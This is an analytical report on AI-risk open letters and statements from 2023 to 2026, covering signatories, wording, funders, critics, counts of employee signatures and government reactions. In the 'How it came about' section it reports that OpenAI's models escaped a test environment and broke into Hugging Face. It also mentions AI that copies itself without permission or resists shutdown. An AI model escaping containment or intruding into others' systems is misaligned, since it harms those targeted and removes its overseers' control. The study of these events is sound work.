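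### Twenty-two words

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested this format instead of a letter in order to draw wider agreement. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a worldwide priority, as should reducing dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The first signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) compared the list to a who's who of the people building the technology, though LeCun again did not sign. Comparing the two texts clause by clause helps explain why a chief executive might sign one and not the other.

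| | Pause letter, March 2023 | One-sentence statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
| How close it is | Systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" | Unstated |
| Who is to blame | Labs in an "out-of-control race" | Nobody |
| Who should act | Labs, and governments if labs refuse | Unstated |
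| What they should do | Stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months or more | Give the risk priority |
| How to check | A public, verifiable pause and outside audits | Unstated |
| Longer-term measures | New regulators, tracking of computing power, liability, watermarks, public research money | None |
| Comparison | Technologies that society has held back, such as human cloning | Dangers that governments already take seriously |

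The sentence is starker than the pause letter in the first row but vaguer in almost every other row. The body of the pause letter does not contain the word "extinction". So the executives were willing to endorse a frightening description of AI, at least when it had no deadline, culprit or instruction. They could sign it and keep training larger models without contradicting themselves. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* listed what the sentence left out, including how severe the risk was, how to reduce it and who should be responsible.

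According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that the center kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short to unite experts who might disagree about specifics. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. In its preface, the center said it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, meaning that everyone would know it, everyone would know that the others knew it, and so on. If the center was right that many researchers were hiding their concern, publishing many names together was a sensible remedy.

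Each claim added to a text can reduce the number of people willing to sign it. Suppose 80 percent of the people invited to sign would accept any given claim, and that they judge each claim independently. Then 33 percent would accept every claim in a text with five (0.8⁵), and 11 percent would accept every claim in a text with ten (0.8¹⁰). The real decline must be gentler, because people's opinions on different claims are correlated and because people like Mostaque sign texts they partly disagree with.

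Nobody has properly tested whether a short statement attracts more support than a long letter by sending different wordings to random halves of a mailing list. The long pause letter has far more signatures than the one-sentence statement, but this is weak evidence against the idea because anyone could sign the letter. The fact that the heads of three rival companies signed the statement is stronger evidence for it, though wording is only part of the explanation. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern AI, said he hadn't signed the earlier letters because he didn't want to criticise Google while he worked there. He left Google after the pause letter came out and before the one-sentence statement, which he signed.

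The Center for AI Safety did better than FLI at checking names. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. It also withheld the names of signatories it considered insufficiently distinguished, because it believed a more select list would carry more authority. One supporter complained that this defeated part of the purpose, since a worried academic gains little from learning that Hinton is worried and would gain more from learning who else in their department is.

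The publicity made a stronger claim than the statement did. The headline on the center's own press release put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the statement doesn't compare the size of the two risks. It puts AI on a list of things that deserve priority, and somebody who thought the chance of extinction was one in a hundred could sign it because they considered that far too high. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, likewise told *New York Times* readers that the group wanted society to rank the danger "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

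### Critics and counter-statements

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major about the harms of large language models, was the first reference in the pause letter. FLI cited it to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Readers could easily have taken the four for allies of the letter, but they objected to it. They said that they had warned in the paper against crediting language models with that kind of intelligence, and that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary. They wanted to discuss the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

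Mitchell added that the letter set priorities that suited FLI's supporters. Gebru objected to hearing about out-of-control AI from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies building it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told the *Observer* that the executives who signed the one-sentence statement could pause AI if they wanted to. Her criticism is hard to answer on behalf of chief executives, but it has less force against professors, who don't control data centres. Another suspicion is that the executives wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Supporting it would require evidence about each company's conduct, which the statement does not contain.

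Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology in Berlin, argued against a pause on the grounds that AI products needed regulation and audits to make them safe, and slowing AI arbitrarily would provide neither. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, so an unenforceable moratorium could have distracted from an enforceable law. But FLI had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and in its letter called for regulators, audits and liability as well as a pause.

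FLI replied that present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power were "also deeply concerning" and that people could work on both sets of problems. Hendrycks said much the same. Neither reply really answers the objection, which was about how journalists and politicians would divide their limited attention. Experiments can test whether warnings about extinction divert attention from other harms.

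Other researchers published their own statements. In April 2023, nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, wrote a calmer letter about the benefits and limitations of AI and the need for research on both. In July, BCS, the British professional body for computing, gathered more than 1,300 signatures for a letter denying that AI is an existential threat and calling it a force for good. That October, LeCun and Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, signed a Mozilla statement arguing that openness makes AI safer and tight control by a few companies does not.

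The counter-statements' signature lists, like the lists they answer, include only supporters. The BCS letter also recommended professional standards for people who work on AI, and BCS awards professional qualifications in computing. That doesn't make its signatories wrong, any more than FLI's mission makes Bengio wrong. The counter-statements do show that a reader who saw only the one-sentence statement would have overestimated how much the experts agreed.

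### Red lines and a prohibition

By 2025 the organisers were asking governments for more. On 22 September, at the United Nations, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for an international agreement on red lines, things that AI systems must never do or be used for. More than 200 politicians and scientists had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but left governments to decide where the lines should go. Signatories as different as a former president and a computer scientist can agree more easily that some red lines should exist than on what they should be. Possible examples ranged from mass surveillance to AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

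Within days of the September call, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected centralised international control of AI. The phrase "red lines" returned to the news in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on the US military's use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Google and OpenAI employees asked for similar limits, and a senator proposed writing them into law. The limits were specific because they came out of a contract dispute, and the September call had no obvious part in producing them.

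The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 was short, like the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence, but it named a policy. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. In the preamble, the institute repeated the Center's hope of creating common knowledge, in nearly the same words.

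Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 sentence but did not sign the new text, which would have stopped a product that some of them had publicly set out to build. This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison in the evidence on wording, because the same company heads had endorsed an equally short text about a worse outcome.

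Even this text is open to interpretation. Nobody has said what share of scientists makes a broad consensus, or who would count them. The definition of superintelligence also varies. In the preamble, it means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". In FLI's press release, which Hardin (2026) reissued the following March in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, it means AI that outperforms all humans at "most" of them. A system could meet the second definition years before it met the first. The release also contains two incompatible summaries of the request. Tegmark said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton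 Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used Tegmark's version in its headline.

Tegmark also said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. FLI's own poll had found that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development and 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety. The 95 percent seems to be everyone outside the 5 percent, including people who were unsure, so he should have cited the 64 percent instead.

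Signatures grew quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000. A later figure of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and by June 2026 FLI was reporting 134,015. At that size the statement is a public petition, and the total is evidence of how many people a campaign can reach. Evidence of expert opinion has to come from the much shorter list of named researchers.

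### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

For its next statement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought participants from well outside science. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers arrived at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. The document version of FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January. Several participants said that Tegmark had invited them.

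FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had watched corporate interests take over the discussion at other conferences. It was a large change from Asilomar, whose principles Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed. It was also selective invitation, which can be a sign of orchestrated agreement. FLI did disclose and explain the exclusion, though it has kept the guest list private.

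The drafting was more collaborative than in 2023. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release, describes several workshops before the final meeting. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, couldn't get to New Orleans but helped with the text. The declaration has 33 principles. Some are strict, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and one repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others, such as the principle that AI should solve "real problems", would be hard to oppose.

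The declaration has 33 principles, which seems to contradict the rule that shorter texts attract broader support. It built its coalition by including something for each member. The teachers' union got protections for children, evangelical groups got a defence of family and faith, and researchers worried about loss of control got off-switches and a ban on systems that resist shutdown. Each group could tolerate the other principles. Weingarten called the result a "key demanding coalition".

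Nguyen reports that even the least popular of the 33 principles won the approval of 94 percent of those present. That figure doesn't show how many people accepted all of them. If every principle had 94 percent support and people judged each one independently, only 13 percent of the room would have accepted the whole list (0.94³³). The true share was surely much higher, because most principles did better than 94 percent and the same few people probably objected to several of them, but only a vote on the complete text could have measured it. Javorsky was struck by how fast such different people agreed. Their speed is a little less striking given that Tegmark chose the guests and that Weingarten's union, for one, had been talking to him for months.

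The unions are the clearest example of reported agreement growing from one document to the next. FLI first told The Verge, Nguyen's outlet, that the signatories included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. It later corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The institute had issued a supplementary statement, printed at the foot of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in which it supports "the spirit" of the principles, affirms the five general themes and adds eight policies of its own, on matters such as collective bargaining and copyright. It doesn't endorse the 33 principles one by one. FLI's press release simply lists the institute as a supporter.

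Whittaker signed the declaration three years after criticising the executives behind the one-sentence statement. She may not have changed her mind, since most of the text concerns how companies behave, which she had wanted to discuss all along. Her signature suggests that the 2023 dispute was partly about who was speaking and what they left out. By December 2026 the page also listed Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI work, so the industry was no longer excluded as it had been at the meeting.

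This coalition is far more diverse than any group of AI researchers. Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, are unlikely to have picked up their views from the same colleagues. The signatories' agreement is good evidence that demands to restrain AI companies appeal to both American parties. But most of them have no special knowledge of whether people can keep control of advanced AI, so their agreement is poor evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

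FLI promoted the declaration with a poll and an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) presented it as a pushback against Silicon Valley, as the coalition intended. Dawn (2026) noted that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regard FLI's work as "doomerism" that will help China. Some of the new relationships lasted. In May, FLI signed a letter that the AFL-CIO Tech Institute had helped to lead, asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). By September, one count of the declaration's supporters had passed a million. The December figure of 908 people covers only the "prominent individuals" whom FLI invites to endorse the text itself. FLI sends everyone else to a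 companion website.

### Who paid for the letters

Critics often say that a small network of wealthy donors is behind these letters, and the donors are few. Musk's $10 million funded FLI's first research grants, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The Center for AI Safety has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave the center about $5 million in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023. It also gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which later helped organise the call for red lines.

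According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, by 2020 Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving, were making large grants to established groups in the field. Three donors, Buterin, Moskovitz and Tallinn, also signed the one-sentence statement.

So there is a network, but no single donor funds it. Open Philanthropy contributed a little over $1 million to FLI's first grants in 2015, a trivial sum compared with Buterin's later gift. FLI, which was behind five of the seven statements, could have run its later campaigns without any money from Moskovitz.

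The donors' other investments make their motives harder to judge. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn later signed the pause letter, which might seem to go against his financial interest, because a pause would have held back a company he partly owned. But it would have held back OpenAI more, since in March 2023 only OpenAI had a model as good as GPT-4. Musk also signed the letter, the same month he incorporated his own AI company.

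Donor money explains why the letters exist and why they came with websites, opinion polls and press officers. It probably also affects which worries get a letter, since nobody has spent $665 million on campaigns about biased hiring software. No evidence has come to light that FLI or the Center for AI Safety paid people to sign or punished those who refused. Some signatories worked at institutions that took the donors' grants, but the money may have created their worry, or the donors may have looked for people who were already worried.

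Dates can help show whether funding shaped a person's opinion or followed it. Russell warned about superintelligence in a newspaper article with Hawking and Tegmark in May 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy paid to launch his center, so the grant can't have caused his opinion. Dates are less reassuring for younger researchers, who may have entered the field on a fellowship from the same donors and would need to find another career if they changed their minds. The same test applies to critics of the letters. Gebru's research institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others, but she had been publishing on bias in AI for years before that.

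## Pacing the Frontier: the July 2026 statement by AI company employees

Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026. Campaign groups had organised most of the earlier letters and then looked for people to sign them. If the employees believed what they signed, the statement is the best evidence so far that many of the people closest to the technology are worried about it. But OpenAI helped shape the text, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so the signatures might partly reflect what employers wanted the public to hear.

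### The request

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" say that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Automating it would be a large step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work to build their successors, and capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

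The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some would object even to holding progress at today's speed. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signatory, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They expect automated research to speed up progress enormously, and they want a way to limit the increase.

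The signatories did not name any tools for pacing. Samuel Hammond, who defended the idea, suggested that AI companies form a consortium, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law, to pay for outside testing and enforce coordinated delays. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that the idea needed "much more clarity".

### How it came about

A week before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Alarm over this probably explains the statement's timing and some of its signatures, but the idea predates the disclosure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

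Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* mentions only their "support". Neither outlet says who wrote the first draft or who paid for the website.

Sam Altman acknowledged OpenAI's part in the wording the day after publication, and told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said that its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed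 to the same need.

A company might help with the wording to soften a text its employees were going to sign anyway, to put their names behind a policy it already favoured, or simply because it agreed with them. Earlier drafts would help show which of these applied here. The only evidence of how the organisers worked is trivial. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers thought it "cooler" to list the pseudonym.

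### Counting the signatures

A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on the day of publication lists 1,134 signatories, 867 of them by name and 267 anonymously. That evening, AI researcher Andrew Trask used slightly later counts to estimate the share of each company's staff who had signed.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Share of all signatures | Trask's estimate of the share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
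| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that staff from such bitter rivals agreed. The rivalry makes a conspiracy among the companies less likely, but three quarters of the signatories worked at one of the two companies that endorsed the text, so their opinions are far from independent. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

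Trask's percentages don't show what share of each company's technical staff signed. He took the size of each company from LinkedIn, which counts everybody who lists the company as an employer, including recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. The launch-day list of signatories also includes recruiters, account executives and a content producer. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,567 people did technical work and 450 of its 546 signatories were among them, 22.5 percent of the technical staff would have signed, more than double the published figure. Any estimate of how many AI researchers are worried would need the actual numbers of technical staff and technical signatories.

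Two mistakes make Trask's share for Google too high. He divided the number of signatories from all of Google, including a security officer at Google Cloud, by the number of staff at Google DeepMind alone. He also counted signatories by searching the web page for each company's name, and some entries contain "Google" twice. So the share of DeepMind staff who signed is probably below 1.9 percent, although the share of its researchers could still be higher.

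A missing signature also does not show that someone disagreed. The blogger Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including that of the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, so at least 190 people who were willing to sign had not done so on the first day. Others may have thought the text too weak or too alarming, feared a manager's reaction, doubted that petitions work, or never heard of it. The counts therefore give only a minimum number of employees who supported the request, and cannot be used to infer whether the other 90 percent of Anthropic's staff were against it.

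Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names from the public. Outsiders can't check these signatures, but they are hard to explain as attempts to please management, because signing anonymously doesn't win a manager's approval. The anonymity also suggests that some employees saw a risk in signing, even at Anthropic, whose chief executive's name was near the top of the list.

The 62 signatures from Meta are probably the most informative individually. On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with him, whereas Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Meta's chief scientist also signed, which must have made it easier for other Meta employees, but their signatures still look more like testimony against interest than Anthropic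 employees' signatures do.

### How far the signatories agree

Seventy of the 1,134 signatories had left a public comment by the end of the first day. Leo Gao of OpenAI was among the most alarmed, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good if done carelessly. He signed because he would rather it be planned in advance than improvised in a crisis.

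Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right thing for the government to pace. He hoped the tools would not be excessive, but he thought many AI capabilities with both civilian and military uses might already justify pacing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

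Other comments differ at least as much:

| Question | One signatory | Another signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Is the present pace dangerous? | David Clyde, OpenAI: afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon | Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic: not yet |
| What would slowing down involve? | Micah Carroll, OpenAI: possibly an indefinite ban on AI development | Grace Atwood, Anthropic: moving effort into safety research, without less research overall |
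| Can people trust governments with this? | Francesca Surraco, Anthropic: binding regulation is needed now | Joseph Krisciunas, OpenAI: "deeply wary" of how any government might use AI |
| What about China? | Michael Thiessen, Google: work with it on safety | Dylan Moore, OpenAI: keep the American lead, and don't slow down while competitors advance |

The signatories' comments show broad support for having the option to slow AI down, but very little agreement on when to use it. Gao and Sawyer, for example, disagree about whether a slowdown would be good, but both want someone to work out how to do one. The Decoder's subheading, which says the signatories "don't actually agree with each other", therefore overstates the disagreement. But the 1,134 signatures don't show that 1,134 people want to slow AI down.

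Only about 6 percent of the signatories chose to comment. People with reservations or unusually strong views have the most reason to comment, so the other signatories may agree with one another more than the comments suggest, though they may also have thought about the statement less.

### Whether the text is too soft

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints his criticism with Mowshowitz's replies. The statement's opening sentence calls a dramatically better future possible but "not guaranteed". Soares thought this an odd way to describe a dispute among experts over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, someone would close it immediately.

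He approved of the next sentence, about capabilities outrunning control. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, when AI's potential includes killing everyone. He also suspected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean models breaking into other companies' computers, while signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity.

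He objected to the phrases "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" for a different reason. He thinks neither measure would work against AI that was rapidly improving itself, so mentioning them makes the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He still called the request "pretty decent", apart from the word "pace", and was glad the statement existed.

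Mowshowitz also found the opening sentence weak and preferred Soares's sentence about stopping. But he thought many people would not have signed a statement containing the word "stop", and he defended the phrase about emerging risks as "maximally ambiguous on purpose". In his view, there are so many good reasons to prepare that people don't need to share a theory of the danger. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a wave of cyberattacks can both want the same tools. Soares had taken the reference to work "already underway" as an attempt to look in control, but Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House.

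The signatories include examples that support each side. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed a text saying that a good future was "not guaranteed", although he put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40 percent. The public could not have guessed that from the statement. But Hadfield doesn't think the present pace is dangerous and would have had trouble signing anything Soares wrote. Mowshowitz is probably right that the vague wording attracted more names, but it also made it harder to tell what each signatory believes.

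### Objections and replies

The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" This is a strong objection to American companies slowing down alone. The signatories had already conceded that countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down, so they asked for an international effort.

The Google engineer Robert O'Callahan (2026) gave a fuller reply in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He says he generally despises the Chinese Communist Party, but thinks that losing control of AI would be as bad for it as for anyone, so its talk of safety may be sincere. An agreement would need ways for each side to check on the other, and he expects these to be very difficult to build. He adds that the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped publishing. This check is limited, because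 a company can publish one model while it trains a better one in private.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual answer is that the companies face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each still gains by racing ahead if the other slows down, and loses customers and influence by slowing down if the other races, so both race. An outside authority that could verify and enforce a slowdown would change these incentives.

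The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects this description. He argues that the situation is now so dangerous that stopping is rational even for a single lab, and that if one lab stopped, others could follow more easily. His argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the signatories disagree about. But some evidence supports Sinofsky. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face incident, so a company can stop for a while without ruining itself.

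The objection applies more fairly to chief executives than to engineers, who can't halt a company's research but can leave. Jacob Coxon, who is on the launch-day list, resigned from Anthropic before mid-September, which is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature. TechRadar's article, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, reports that he told the BBC there was "a strong chance that we could all die" at the current pace.

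Critics also suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive". O'Callahan replied that every signatory he knew was sincere, and guessed that the accusation came partly from fear that the signatories might be right. Krisciunas had called himself "firmly opposed to regulatory capture" in his signing comment.

This answers the charge against the engineers better than the charge against their employers, because an executive could support the statement for commercial advantage even if an engineer supports it out of worry. A coordinated slowdown might keep the leading companies in their current order, which would suit Anthropic and OpenAI while they are ahead, but it would also delay the products they want to sell. Whether smaller companies would suffer depends on the design of tools that don't exist yet.

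### Reception in Washington and Beijing

Members of Congress soon used the statement for their own purposes. Representative Ted Lieu connected it with a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause AI development. He quoted the statement's warning about losing control and told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". That roughly described the tools the signatories wanted, but Sanders was asking the companies to pause immediately.

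In mid-September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Asked about it at a golf tournament in Ireland, President Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also called the dire warnings exaggerated, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, so suspicion of the companies' motives had reached the administration.

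China's foreign ministry was also critical, but of Amodei's essay rather than the July statement. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, explain that the essay Guo was responding to combined a call for a slowdown with a call to keep advanced chips from China. The employees had asked for international cooperation and had not mentioned chips. Castillo and Chan also note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on managing AI security risks.

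Within two weeks the US and Chinese governments were discussing the subject. In late September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without discussing what the term meant, and the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

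These talks are the closest yet to the international effort that the employees requested, but nobody has shown that the statement led to the talks. The leaders had other reasons to discuss AI by then, including the security incidents and the chief executives' own warnings. An incident channel would help in an emergency, but it would not let either country verify that the other had slowed down.

Congress did less, and four months after the statement advocates were still asking it to act. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) describes House Democrats asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the incoming Congress to set safety standards after Democrats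 won a majority in the November elections. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposed a special committee on the danger of automated AI research, which the employees had singled out in their statement.

Any pacing agreement would also need testers whom both companies and foreign governments trust. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House was having staff at the government's AI testing centre report informally to one of its own offices. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the arrangement raised concerns about that independence.

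### Organised or orchestrated

Most signs suggest that the employees' agreement was organised rather than orchestrated. Some had expressed these views publicly before the statement existed. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, for example, had published an essay in March on restraining AI development for the sake of safety. Others had changed their minds and explained why. Mo Bavarian of OpenAI wrote that a few years earlier he had thought it premature to work on keeping AI aligned with human intentions. He now considered it the most critical problem because of how fast the models had improved and what they had recently done. But most signatories are not public figures, so outsiders have no earlier statements to compare with their signatures.

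The organisers also published the signatories' reservations next to their names, unlike the geneticists who hid their differences over radiation in 1956. Anyone trying to fake agreement would have left out Achiam's doubts and Krisciunas's "conflicted endorsement".

The drafting and invitation process is less reassuring. Altman confirmed that OpenAI contributed to the wording but did not say how much. The coverage does not report how many people the organisers approached or how many declined. Mowshowitz inferred from the many famous names that the organisers had focused on senior staff. If so, the prominent signatories are a selected group, although the website allowed other employees to add their names later.

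Publicity about the statement mostly matched what it said. The exception was Anthropic, which welcomed "broad agreement across the field" when, by Trask's count, about 4 percent of the staff of three companies had signed.

No evidence has emerged that an employer rewarded people for signing or punished them for refusing. Employees can feel pressure without either, and those at Anthropic could easily see what the chief executive and several co-founders thought. Anthropic's higher rate of signing might reflect such pressure, or the company's appeal to people who were worried about AI before they applied. But about nine in ten of its staff had not signed by the first evening, and deliberate pressure from the company would probably have produced more signatures.

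## What lab leaders say and what they stand to gain

Dario Amodei signed the employees' statement of July 2026 while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI, whose researchers had helped shape the statement, was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The heads of AI companies have warned about their own technology for years, and critics suspect them of advertising it or of seeking rules that would hurt competitors. One way to check these suspicions is to compare what they said before and after they had AI to sell.

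### Six leaders over time

| Leader | Early statement | 2023 to 2024 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | Asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI | Told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous"; backed tools for slowing AI in 2026 |
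| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2016, while at Google: a technical paper on AI accidents | Put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent | Called for mandatory testing, then for a "speed limit" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2012, two years after co-founding DeepMind: told Musk that AI could follow people to Mars | Compared the risks to climate change | Proposed a standards body |
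| Elon Musk, xAI | 2014: AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Signed the pause letter and founded xAI | Agreed with Amodei's call to slow down |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Saw no existential risk in the next year's models | Argued for giving everyone superintelligence |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | – | Said AI was "no different than how microwaves work" | Argued that open models make America safer |

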